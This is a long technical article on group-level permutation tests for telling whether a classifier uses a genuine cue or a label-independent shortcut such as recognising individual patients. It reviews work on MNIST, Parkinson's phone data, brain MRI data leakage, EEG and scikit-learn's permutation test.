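# Permutation tests for whether an image classifier has learned a genuine cue or a label-independent shortcut

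## Why high accuracy does not show what a classifier learned

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Developers train it on images whose classes they already know, the training set, adjusting it until its answers match those classes. They then run it on images held back from training, the test set, and report its accuracy, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly. High accuracy shows that the classifier has some reliable method of classifying the images, but not which method. A permutation test, in which the developers reassign the class labels and train the classifier again, can detect one kind of unwanted method.

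The simplest case uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. A small neural network was trained to sort the digits into two arbitrary classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. No common feature marks the first class, yet the network classified about 98.5% of the test images correctly after only five passes through the training images. It only needs to recognize the ten digit shapes and learn which class each belongs to, so any other division into two groups of five should be about as easy to learn. Researchers confirmed this by retraining the network on every such division, and about nine in ten gave an accuracy at least as high.

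The network recognizes digits well, but its 98.5% accuracy does not show that the digits 0 to 4 share a visible property that the others lack. The same problem can arise with several hundred images from each of ten patients, five of whom have a disease. A network that can tell the ten patients apart can score close to 100% without using any sign of the disease, and its answer for an eleventh patient would then be useless.

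A *group* is a source of many images that share one label, such as a patient, a bacterial isolate (a strain grown from one sample) or, in the example above, a digit. The *cue* is the image feature that the classifier is meant to use, such as a sign of disease.

### Two kinds of shortcut

Recognising the group and recalling its label is a form of shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three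 give the right answer on test images with the same arrangement, so those images cannot show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had used position.

In another of their examples, a classifier seems to identify cows but relies on the grass around them, so it fails on a cow at the beach. They also describe a pupil who memorises a history chapter and does well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding it.

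If we relabel half the cow photographs "not cow" and half the other photographs "cow", grass no longer predicts the label. Grass is a *label-aligned shortcut*, an unintended feature that correlates with the true labels. Rote learning is a *label-independent shortcut* because it works for any assignment of labels. If the history book printed different answers, the pupil could memorise those with the same effort and get the same mark.

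Comparing the true labels with reassigned ones therefore detects a shortcut that works equally well with any labels, but not one that is correlated with the true labels. A classifier that relies on grass to identify cows does better with the true labels than with reassigned ones, just as a classifier that recognises cows does. The same is true of a classifier that relies on which scanner produced an image, if the hospital uses that scanner only for patients with the disease.

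### Many images from few patients

Medical and biological datasets are prone to the label-independent shortcut because researchers often collect many images from each subject. A brain scan, for example, yields a stack of slices, and each slice can serve as a separate image. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) examines a dataset of 3,064 slices from 233 recorded patients, about 13 per patient, and every patient has only one type of tumour. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* (2026) uses a public collection of 3,562 images from 89 people, about 40 per person. The collection's files do not record which image came from which person, so nobody can keep a person's images together when dividing the collection or reassign labels person by person.

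The number of patients matters more than the number of images for learning what a disease looks like, because forty images of one person's blood all show a single case. Those forty images are still enough for a classifier to learn to recognise that person.

The practice is widespread in research on Alzheimer's disease. The systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) found that around 31% of the studies it covered fed the classifier slices or patches of scans, and that few of the neural-network studies among them reported assigning each participant's data to only the training set or only the test set. The scoping review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) lists scanner noise, head position and movement during the scan among the non-anatomical signatures a model can memorise to identify a patient.

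In *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise individual patients from medical images. Given one chest X-ray from each of 20 people and another X-ray of one of them, it found the match 99.1% of the time. Among 1,000 people, it found the match 92.3% of the time. For brain scans, the figure among 20 people was 99.2%. Simple comparison of the X-ray images found the right person among 20 only 31% of the time, so the network had learned something subtler than overall resemblance. But Alves and colleagues trained it to match people, which diagnostic classifiers are not trained to do, so their result does not show that a diagnostic classifier uses the identifying information in the images.

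Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, give more direct evidence of a shortcut, though they studied recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) rather than images. They used 8,267 two-second segments from 63 people, 33 with major depression and 30 without, to compare two ways of testing a depression classifier. The first allowed segments from the same person in both the training and test sets, while the second kept each person's segments in only one set. The first inflated the score, and the researchers conclude that apparent success at diagnosis can come partly from recognising the person.

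A high score on such data does not always come from recognising patients. Li and Oluwadare trained four networks on the brain-tumour slices, and balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the tumour types) was 3 to 5 percentage points higher when slices of the same patient could fall in both the training and test sets. The networks still scored 92% to 95% on patients who were not in the training set. Li and Oluwadare could not attribute the difference to patient identity itself, because slices from one patient also share anatomy and scanning conditions. The size of the problem varies between datasets, so it is worth measuring in each one.

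### The test in outline

The measurement is based on the permutation test, whose theory Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman worked out in the 1930s. Suppose ten patients took a drug, ten did not, and those who took it recovered faster on average. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, we shuffle the labels "drug" and "no drug" among the twenty patients many times and recompute the difference after each shuffle. If shuffled labels often give a difference as large as the real one, the real one is no evidence that the drug works.

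The *null hypothesis* is the assumption the researcher tries to discredit, here that the drug makes no difference. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means the real result would be unusual if the null hypothesis were true.

A permutation test for a classifier measures its accuracy and swaps labels between whole groups of images. The null hypothesis is, roughly, that the classifier is no more accurate with the true labels than with any other assignment of labels to the same groups.

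1. Decide what counts as a group, and list the groups with their true labels.
2. Divide the images into a training set and a test set, with images of every group in both, so that the shortcut is available.
3. Train the classifier with the true labels and test it. The result is the *observed accuracy*.
4. Permute the labels among the groups. All images of a group take its new label, in the training set and the test set alike, and the images themselves stay as they are. This is one *relabelling*.
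5. Train the classifier afresh on the relabelled training set, test it on the relabelled test set and note the accuracy. Repeat for every possible relabelling, or for a large random sample. The accuracies together form the *null accuracy distribution*.
6. Compute the p-value: the share of relabellings whose accuracy is at least the observed accuracy.

Suppose a dataset contains eight people, with one training image and one test image of each. Persons 1 to 4 are patients and persons 5 to 8 are healthy. In one relabelling, persons 2 and 3 become "healthy" and persons 5 and 8 become "patients". Signs of the disease can no longer separate the two classes, because each class now contains two sick and two healthy people. A classifier that uses the shortcut of recognising individuals can still be accurate, because each person has the same new label in both images. For example, if it learns from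 the training image that person 2 is "healthy", it will be right when it recognises person 2 in the test image.

If the relabelled runs score as high as the true one, the accuracy is no evidence that the classifier found the cue, even if it is close to 100%. If hardly any relabelled runs score that high, the classifier is using something correlated with the true labels, which may be the cue or another feature, such as grass.

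### From phone recordings to images

The method began with smartphone data from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease repeatedly perform short tasks on their phones for months, such as tapping the screen or holding a vowel. In *On the analysis of personalized medication response*, Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2017) trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to tell ten patients from ten healthy participants, using 100 recordings from each person. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random recording from a patient above a random one from a healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. They then shuffled the labels between people, keeping all of each person's recordings under one label, and trained the classifier again. It separated arbitrary groups of ten people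 about as well as it had separated patients from healthy participants. The random forest could also identify the individual participant, with an AUC slightly above the one for diagnosis, although a random guess at the person's identity would be right only one time in twenty.

They called this a "digital fingerprint" and noted that part of it might be unrelated to the body. For example, a participant who does the walking task in a short room has to turn round more often, and the phone's motion sensor probably registers the turns.

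That first paper compared the scores by eye. In December of the same year, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) set out a formal test in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, with a null hypothesis ("the classifier is not performing disease recognition"), an algorithm and a p-value. They named the problem *identity confounding*, meaning that the classifier learns to link data to diagnosis through the person's identity.

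Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tried the test on simulated data, where the truth is known. In one simulation, 20 artificial people differed from one another but the disease had no effect. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.80, which might look like a modest success in a real study. The median AUC of the relabelled runs was 0.77 and the p-value was 0.30, so the test correctly gave no sign that the classifier had recognised the disease. When they added a disease effect, the AUC rose to 0.97, and none of the 10,000 relabelled runs reached that value.

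The journal version, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019), tests classifiers for Parkinson's disease on data from mPower participants. With voice recordings from 22 participants, the AUCs from 1,000 relabellings centred on 0.95, and the AUC with the true labels fell in the middle of them. The classifier's score of about 0.95 therefore came almost entirely from recognising the 22 voices. With the tapping data, the AUC with the true labels fell in the upper tail of the relabelled runs, so that classifier had learned something related to the disease as well as the participants' identities.

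The relabelled scores fell as the number of participants rose (from 22 to 42 to 240 for the voice task), because more people are harder to tell apart. The larger sets also had fewer recordings per person, which may have contributed. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues, which found that 28 of 62 diagnostic papers with repeated measurements had put the same person's records in both training and test sets.

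In January 2026 three researchers applied a test of the same form to image classifiers and called it "stochastic proof by contradiction". The digit experiment described above is theirs. The test assumes that the classifier depends on the true cue. If it does, it should fail once the labels no longer follow that cue, so performing as well as before contradicts the assumption. But a classifier does not have to fail to get a small p-value. It can do very well on every relabelling, as long as it does slightly better with the true labels.

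The two procedures are essentially the same. Both permute labels by whole groups, retrain, retest and report the share of runs that score at least as well as the run with the true labels, so the earlier simulations and phone data are also evidence about the image test. The 2026 work applies the procedure to neural networks and images, uses accuracy where the earlier papers used AUC, and tries every possible relabelling when there are few enough. It also describes the test in terms of causal inference, with the label as the equivalent of a medical treatment. It looks like an independent rediscovery, because its 42 references include a general paper by Ojala and Garriga on permutation tests for classifiers but none of the work by Chaibub Neto and colleagues.

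## Choosing what to permute and stating the null hypothesis

We move labels between whole groups so that the group shortcut still works. If we shuffle the labels image by image, images of the same patient end up with different labels, and recognising the patient no longer predicts the label. The relabelled runs then score near chance whatever the classifier has learned, so almost any classifier that does well with the true labels gets a small p-value.

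### A toy set of twelve images

In a small example, four people have three images each. Persons A and B are sick (S), and C and D are healthy (H). Each person's first two images are for training and the third is for testing.

| Person | True labels | One relabelling by person | One relabelling by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S S S | S S S | S H S |
| B | S S S | H H H | H H S |
| C | H H H | S S S | S S H |
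| D | H H H | H H H | H S H |

Suppose a classifier recognises each person perfectly but has learned nothing about the disease. It gives each test image the label of that person's two training images, and guesses if those labels differ. With the true labels, it classifies all four test images correctly.

Shuffling labels between people gives six ways to call two of the four people sick. The classifier gets all four test images right in each case, so the p-value is 6/6, or 1, and the test gives no sign that the classifier has found the disease. Shuffling labels between images gives 924 ways to assign six S labels to the twelve images. The classifier averages about 45% accuracy across these and gets all four test images right in only about 44 of them. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the same classifier passes. With hundreds of images per person, it would pass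 by a wide margin, because shuffled labels would almost never agree within a person.

The gap can be very large. In the simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues where the disease had no effect, the group-level p-value was 0.30. Even an AUC of 0.77, slightly below the classifier's own, would have a p-value of about 6 in 100 million under their approximate null distribution for labels shuffled recording by recording.

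Shuffling by person tests the null hypothesis that the classifier does not recognise the disease. If we shuffle by recording instead, the null hypothesis is that it recognises neither the disease nor the person, so a small p-value means only that it recognises at least one of them.

### The image-level test in standard software

The usual form of the test shuffles single examples. Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied it in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* as a way to check whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. Their second test shuffles feature values within each class to check whether the classifier uses the dependency between features. The Python library scikit-learn implements the first test as *permutation_test_score*, whose documented null hypothesis is that "features and targets are independent".

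Scikit-learn's worked example, *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, uses measurements of three species of iris. The classifier's accuracy is far above that of 1,000 runs with shuffled labels, but not when random numbers replace the measurements. The test suits these data because each row describes a different flower. Every example is therefore its own group, and shuffling labels between examples is the same as shuffling them between groups.

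When each patient contributes forty images, image and label are dependent even if the disease is invisible, because the image reveals the patient and the patient has a fixed label. The standard function tests whether image and label are independent. A small p-value from it is valid evidence against independence, but has no bearing on whether the classifier found the cue.

The function's "groups" option permutes labels only within each group, whereas a group-level test needs to permute them between groups. If every image of a patient has the same label, shuffling within patients leaves the labels unchanged, so the p-value is at or near 1 for any classifier that trains the same way each time. Anyone who wants the group-level test has to write their own shuffling code.

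### Nested subclasses in brain recordings

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2018) calls the groups "subclasses", and calls them "nested" when each occurs in only one class.

In one of their examples, they took EEG recordings of ten people looking at faces and ten other people looking at houses, with 30 recordings per person. A linear classifier told the two kinds of recording apart with 82.4% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. They then swapped labels between people, keeping each person's recordings under a single label, so that each new class held five people who had seen faces and five who had seen houses. Across 1,000 such relabellings, accuracy averaged 78.5%, so most of the apparent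 success came from differences between people. The remaining 3.9 percentage points were still statistically significant (p < 0.045).

In Jamalabadi and colleagues' other example, the groups are less obvious. Nineteen people memorised strings of digits and letters in two sessions each, and the classifier had to tell from a single recording whether the person had just seen a digit or a letter. It trained and tested within one person's session, so differences between people could not help it. But there were only ten digits and ten letters, each shown 18 times, and a classifier might learn the brain's response to "7" or "K" without finding anything that digits have in common. Classification was significant at the 0.05 level in 16 of the 38 sessions when they shuffled single recordings, and in 11 when they kept all recordings of a character together.

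Jamalabadi and colleagues also derived the size of the bias for linear classifiers when the classes do not differ. Expected accuracy is 50% only if the *intraclass correlation* is zero. This correlation is σ²(S) / (σ²(S) + σ²(W)), where σ²(S) is the variance between groups of the same class and σ²(W) is the variance within a group. Expected accuracy rises with the correlation and falls as the number of groups grows, which fits the drop in relabelled scores that Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw with more participants. Jamalabadi and colleagues quote an average correlation of 0.19 for neuroscience data, with values up to 0.74, so the bias is probably common.

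In the simulations, shuffling by group removed the false positives. But when the groups differed from each other much more than the classes did, the test was slightly too strict, so it can miss a weak cue.

### Which unit is the group

Medical images are often nested, with slices within a scan, scans within a patient, and patients within a hospital. The unit to permute is the largest one whose images all share a label and might share recognisable features. That unit is the patient if each hospital contributed both sick and healthy people, and the hospital if each contributed only one class. In the second case, permuting patients would give patients from the same hospital different labels and destroy the hospital shortcut, just as permuting images destroys the patient shortcut. However, permuting hospitals allows very few relabellings in a study with only four of them.

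Jamalabadi and colleagues argue that several levels of nesting are numerically equivalent to one because the variances of the levels add up. That seems wrong for permutation. If each person contributed ten sessions and we permuted sessions, one person's sessions would land in both classes, although they still share everything that identifies the person.

In other cases the choice depends on the question. One of their examples is a classifier that separates male from female faces by picking out women with long hair. The experimenter has to decide whether that is a real sex difference or a matter of fashion. But if the classifier succeeds because the same few faces appear repeatedly, all pictures of a face belong in one group regardless of the question.

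### Two readings of the null hypothesis

So far the null hypothesis has been a rough statement, that the true labels are no easier to learn than any others. The January 2026 paper that brought the test to image classifiers gives a formal version. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, write it, with the subscripts left out, as

x ⊥ W | b

where x is an image, b is the group it comes from, W is the label of that group, and ⊥ means "is independent of". In words: once we know which group an image comes from, the image and the label carry no information about each other.

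This null hypothesis can be read in two ways, and the first makes it trivially true. On that reading, a group's label is a fixed fact about it, such as patient 7 having a tumour. Once we know that an image shows patient 7, the label is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The null hypothesis is therefore true of every dataset, even one in which every sick patient has a large tumour, so no experiment could count against it.

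On the second reading, the group could have received a different label. Wadduwage and colleagues use this reading. They regard the label as a treatment in the sense of the *potential outcomes* framework, a theory of causal inference associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. For example, an experimenter might take eight dishes of bacteria, add an antibiotic to four chosen by lot, and photograph all eight. Each dish has two potential sets of photographs, one with the antibiotic and one without, and we only ever see one of them. Fisher's *sharp null hypothesis* is that the two sets are identical for every dish.

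If the null hypothesis is true, a different random assignment would have produced the same photographs with different labels. The test can therefore leave the images as they are and permute only the labels. Each relabelled dataset is one that the experiment could have produced.

The formula is slightly weaker than the sharp null because it allows the two sets of photographs to differ by random noise, as long as they have the same distribution. It also describes only one image at a time, whereas the test needs the same independence to hold for all the images jointly, because the classifier trains on all of them.

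Wadduwage and colleagues add that under the null hypothesis, reassigning labels "should not increase accuracy beyond chance". This is misleading if chance means 50%, because nearly all the accuracy in their digit experiment remained after relabelling. Under the null hypothesis, the true labels have no systematic advantage over the reassigned ones.

The treatment reading is natural for an antibiotic added to a dish, but it fits poorly when the label is a patient's diagnosis or a strain's inherited resistance. We can perhaps imagine the same strain without its resistance genes, but nobody assigned those genes to strains at random.

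### Exchangeability

A version that works for both kinds of data makes no mention of treatments:

*Given the images and the number of groups in each class, every assignment of the labels to the groups was as likely as the true one.*

Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability* of the labels across groups. Chaibub Neto and colleagues state that their test assumes it. It means that P(W = w | X) is the same for every relabelling w, where X stands for all the images and W for their labelling.

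Suppose there are M possible labellings, including the true one, and we rank them by the accuracy the classifier reaches with each. If all the labellings were equally likely, the true one would be equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks among the best k would then be at most k/M, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%.

In Fisher's best-known example, a lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups of each kind and serves them in random order, so there are 70 possible arrangements of the two kinds. If she cannot tell the difference, her answers would have been the same under any arrangement, and the chance that the true one matches her answers completely is 1/70, or about 1.4%. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) points out that the argument depends on the experimenter's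 random ordering and needs no assumption about how the lady forms her opinions.

The test also needs no assumption about how a neural network forms its answers. According to *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing*, Fisher's procedure gives a valid p-value with any test statistic in a randomised experiment. The accuracy of a newly trained network is therefore a valid statistic, though an unusual one.

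Without random assignment, exchangeability is an assumption that researchers have to justify. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) separates two terms that many people use interchangeably. "Randomization" is a physical act that makes the assignment random, and "permutation" is a step in an algorithm that computes a significance level. A program can permute the labels of any dataset and compute a p-value, even if nothing was randomly assigned.

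Jamalabadi and colleagues use a balanced shuffle, in which each new class takes half its groups from each old one. With ten groups per class, this gives 31,752 distinct divisions, and it removes the class difference completely. But the true labelling is not balanced in this sense, so it does not belong to the set it is ranked against, and the k/M argument does not strictly apply. The method also requires equal numbers of groups in the two classes. Permuting the labels without restriction avoids both problems, although some of the relabellings will be nearly the same as the true labelling.

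### When exchangeability is reasonable and when it is doubtful

The condition holds by design if the experimenter assigned the labels at random, for example by giving each mouse a drug or a placebo, or by adding an antibiotic to some dishes and not others. The unit we permute has to be the unit that was randomized. If the experimenter assigned treatments to whole cages of mice, each cage is one group, and we permute the labels between cages.

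Researchers can check the test by planting a cue, which is an artificial feature added to the images. They decide which groups get the cue, so they can assign it at random. Wadduwage and colleagues instead fixed the two classes in advance, which is probably harmless for the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9. Their other set, FashionMNIST, contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. They tinted one class red (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats) and left the other untinted (sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots). Even without the tint, this largely separates clothes from footwear, which a network might find easier to learn than a random split. The shirts make it harder, though, because they resemble the T-shirts and pullovers in the opposite class. Drawing the classes at random would have resolved this question without extra work.

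Real labels raise harder problems, and three situations are common.

Relatedness between bacterial strains can produce a small p-value even if resistance leaves no visible trace. Suppose five resistant isolates belong to one species and five susceptible isolates to another. The true labels group isolates that look alike, while most relabellings split both species between the classes, so a classifier may well do better with the true labels. The same can happen within a species if the resistant isolates descend from a recent common ancestor. Wadduwage and colleagues apply the test to bacterial isolates, several of them from the same species, and do not discuss whether their labels are exchangeable.

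If most of the sick people in a study came from a specialist hospital and most of the healthy ones from a local clinic, the true labels, unlike randomly permuted ones, roughly match which scanner took each image. Permuting labels only within each site can restore exchangeability if people from the same site are comparable with each other. Studies that match each patient with a healthy person of the same age and sex need a similar restriction, because the two members of a pair always have different labels by design.

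Finally, people often form classes because the members resemble each other, as with species and many categories of tissue. The resemblance may then be the cue that the classifier should use, in which case a small p-value is the right result. The arithmetic is the same as for the related strains, so we need knowledge of the subject to tell whether a resemblance is the cue or an accident of sampling.

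The number of images per group can also break the condition, for example if doctors scan sick patients more often than healthy ones. Wadduwage and colleagues argue that unequal class sizes do no harm because the relabelled datasets have the same imbalance, which is true if every group supplies the same number of images. If one patient supplies 300 images and another 30, swapping their labels changes the share of images in each class, and so changes the accuracy a classifier can reach by always choosing the larger class. The p-value would still be valid if labels had been randomly assigned to patients. But if sick patients have more images because they are sick, the true labelling differs systematically from the relabelled ones for a reason unrelated to what the images show.

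If exchangeability fails or nobody can defend it, the p-value still gives the rank of the true labelling among all the labellings. A p-value of 1/252 then means that the classifier did better with the true labels than with any of the other 251 labellings of the same ten groups, not that a useless classifier would get such a result only once in 252 times. Large p-values are less affected, because a network that reaches 98% with most relabellings can reach 98% without the cue, however the true labels came about.

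### Groups with more than one label

The basic scheme assumes that all images in a group share one label, but often they do not. A tissue slide may contain both tumour and normal patches, and a patient may have scans from before and after treatment. Such groups have no single label to permute.

Kong and Li (2026) used one way round this in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, a study of language models. They trained a linear classifier on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, to predict how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. The four possible labels were that the evidence favours a claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question. The 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios with eight prompts each, and prompts from the same scenario could have different labels. For each of 1,000 permutations, Kong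 and Li drew a separate one-to-one mapping of the four labels for every scenario. In one scenario, "favours" might become "challenges" throughout, and in the next it might become "unresolved". Prompts from the same scenario that shared a label before the permutation therefore still share one afterwards.

They changed only the training labels and tested each classifier on 98 separate prompts with their true labels. Recognising scenarios therefore doesn't help a classifier in the relabelled runs, and this version of the test cannot show how much that shortcut could improve performance. Measuring that requires changing the test labels along with the training labels.

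With two classes and one label per group, using separate mappings means tossing a coin for each group to decide whether to keep or flip its label. Four groups then have 16 possible labellings instead of six, including one in which every group is labelled sick. The null hypothesis also changes, because the number of groups in each class is no longer fixed under it.

The brain imaging literature has a more general scheme that covers groups containing both classes. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes *whole-block* exchangeability, where entire blocks of observations are swapped with their internal order intact, from *within-block* exchangeability, where observations are shuffled only inside their own block. The group-level test is of the whole-block kind. Tumour and normal patches from the same slide need the within-block kind, which scikit-learn's "groups" option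 provides, as long as the patches of one slide are comparable with each other. If every slide has equally many patches of each class, recognising the slide does not help a classifier predict the label.

Researchers can combine the two shuffles when data have both kinds of structure. *Multi-level block permutation* describes a procedure in which the researcher specifies at each level whether blocks may be swapped or must stay in place. The procedure controls the false positive rate even when observations depend strongly on each other, but it loses some statistical power because each restriction reduces the number of permitted rearrangements.

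## Splitting images between training and testing

The test above uses a *within-group split* (also called "record-wise" or "slice-level"), which places images of every group in both the training set and the test set. A *group-held-out split* ("subject-wise" or "subject-level") keeps all images of a group on the same side, so the test set contains only groups the classifier has never seen. We can permute the labels in the same way with either split, but the null accuracy distribution measures something different for each.

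With a within-group split, a retrained classifier can recognise the groups and recall their new labels. The null distribution shows how accurate it can get that way, which was about 98% in the digit experiment. If we held out whole digits instead, a network that had never seen a 7 could not infer which class we had assigned it to. Recognising groups would then not help, and the null distribution would show how accurate a classifier can get by luck with that number of groups. This distribution normally lies near chance, which is 50% for two equal classes.

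### Brain scans with random labels

The clearest evidence from images comes from *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people from OASIS, a public collection. They kept eight slices per person and trained three neural networks to tell patients from healthy people. They then gave each of the 200 people a random label, the same for all eight slices, and trained the networks again. They ran both experiments with each kind of split.

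| Network | Slices split at random, true labels | Slices split at random, random labels | People held out, true labels | People held out, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, last layers retrained | 94.2% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 53.4% |
| VGG16, all layers retrained | 97.0% | 94.8% | 66.1% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.0% | 93.7% | 68.9% | 50.8% |

When slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, the networks were almost as accurate with random labels as with real diagnoses, and one was slightly more accurate with random labels. When the test set contained only people who were absent from the training set, accuracy with random labels fell to about 50%.

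The random labels amount to a single relabelling, so they give one value from each null distribution and no p-value. That hardly matters for the gap between the splits, which is more than 40 percentage points. It matters more for the gap between true and random labels when people were held out, which was 13 to 18 points. The networks probably did find something related to the diagnosis, but it could have included sex differences as well as the disease, since 73 of the healthy people were women, against 59 of the patients.

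For Parkinson's disease, the same networks learned nothing that carried over to new people. On scans of 100 recently diagnosed patients and 100 healthy people, they scored 94% to 96% when slices were split at random, but 47% to 48% when the test slices came from people who were not in the training set.

The inflation was worst in small datasets. When Yagis and colleagues drew subsets of 34 people from the Alzheimer's data, accuracy rose to about 99% with slices split at random, but fell to between 54% and 57% with people held out. With fewer people, the disease is harder to learn but individuals are easier to recognise, so incorrectly splitting by slice can give higher accuracy on a smaller dataset.

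An earlier study by Hon and Khan reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people, and its published code confirms that it split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues list nine studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with clear leakage of this kind, which reported accuracies of 90% to 99.9%. The problem also occurs in eye scans. Wadduwage and colleagues cite a study in which splitting by image raised accuracy by up to 30%, because neighbouring slices of an eye are nearly identical.

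Designs based on slices or patches are still common and make up about 31% of the 278 studies in the 2026 review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*. Using slices is not an error as long as all of a person's slices stay on the same side of the split. But only about 4% of the studies tested their classifier on an independent set of patients, which would have exposed an incorrect split.

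### When identity alone gives the diagnosis

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, ran the group-level permutation test with both splits on the same data, which were hand movements rather than images. Cameras tracked markers on the hands of twenty children with autism and twenty without as each child reached for a bottle 40 times.

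With a within-group split, the classifier assigned all 40 children to the right class. Cavallo and colleagues then permuted the diagnoses between children 100 times. Every relabelled run scored above 50%, and the p-value was 0.170. Because the original run had scored 100%, about 17 of the 100 relabelled runs must have scored 100% too. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier to identify each child, it was again right every time.

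With children held out, accuracy was 75%, the null distribution lay around 50%, and the p-value was 0.01. The movements therefore contain something that distinguishes children with autism, even when those children were not in the training data.

The within-group test missed the real cue, probably because the classifier could already get a perfect score by recognising the children. When the shortcut alone gives 100% accuracy, a real cue cannot raise it further, so a large p-value from a within-group test does not rule out a cue.

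Ugail and colleagues isolated the shortcut in another way in their EEG study of depression. They trained a classifier only to recognise the 63 people, without showing it any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it named. This separated depressed from healthy people perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, and would have worked equally well for any other fixed trait, such as blood group.

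The ordinary depression classifier had an AUC of 0.9996 with the within-group split and 0.939 with people held out. The held-out score is still high, so the recordings may well contain a sign of depression. The within-group score also varied far less between repeated splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 against 0.045. This small variation only means that recognising people was easy in every split, so it is not a reason to trust the score more.

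### Holding out everything that belongs to a group

Splitting images by date does not stop a classifier from using patient identity as a shortcut. Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 15 people from EEG recorded on one day and tested it on recordings made 199 days later. It identified the right person 75% of the time, against about 7% for guessing. Putting a patient's older scans in the training set and newer ones in the test set is still a within-group split.

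The shortcut can also return when researchers choose a classifier's settings, such as how strongly to penalise complicated rules. They usually do this by splitting the training data again and keeping the settings that work best. Cavallo and colleagues put data from the same child on both sides of this inner split, but still tested the finished classifier on a child it had not seen. Accuracy fell from 75% to 58%, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.11). The inner split had favoured settings that suit recognising individuals, which in this case lowered the final score because the final test was sound.

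Another leak comes from data augmentation, in which developers enlarge a dataset with rotated or otherwise altered copies of its images. If they make the copies before splitting the images at random, versions of the same picture can end up in both the training and test sets. They should split first and augment only the training set.

### The objection that holding people out underfits

Saeb and colleagues, who counted the 28 record-wise papers mentioned earlier, recommended in 2017 that researchers test on people left out of training whenever the aim is diagnosis. Two reviewers had reservations, and *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains their comments and a response from Saeb's group. Cross-validation means dividing the data into parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the rest.

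Max Little objected that when accuracy drops after people are held out, the cause may be *underfitting*, in which the classifier fails to learn a relationship present in the data as a whole. The within-group score need not be inflated. Each person's recordings tend to form a cluster with its own typical values. In one set of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, Little compared the values of a single feature in each person with the values in everybody else, and the two distributions differed for every person. Cross-validation assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and holding out a person breaks that assumption. If the missing cluster is part of the pattern that the classifier needs, the classifier underfits.

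He also disputed that a within-group split makes the test data depend on the training data. In his mixture model, each recording is an independent draw from its person's cluster, so once we know which person each recording came from, one recording doesn't help us predict another. Such data satisfy the usual assumptions of cross-validation when we split them at random.

Saeb's group replied that a diagnostic system has to work on new patients, so the test should use people the system has not seen. They wrote that with a within-group split and a small dataset, a system could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

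The two sides were partly estimating different quantities. In Little's mixture model, a within-group split correctly estimates how well the classifier will do on further recordings *of the same people*. That estimate is rarely useful for a diagnostic test, because those people's diagnoses are already known. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the choice of split depends on the intended use. A classifier meant for new patients should be tested on new patients, while a system that predicts the course of a known patient's disease should be trained on that patient's past data and tested on later data.

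As Little pointed out, a drop in accuracy does not by itself identify its cause. The permutation test can distinguish between the two explanations, because a within-group classifier that had learned only the disease would lose its accuracy after relabelling.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on data simulated from Little's mixture model. Each of 20 simulated people had a personal average, their recordings varied independently around it, and the disease had no effect. The within-group AUC was 0.89, and 47% of the relabellings gave an AUC at least as high. The classifier had therefore reached 0.89 by recognising people alone, even though the recordings met Little's independence condition.

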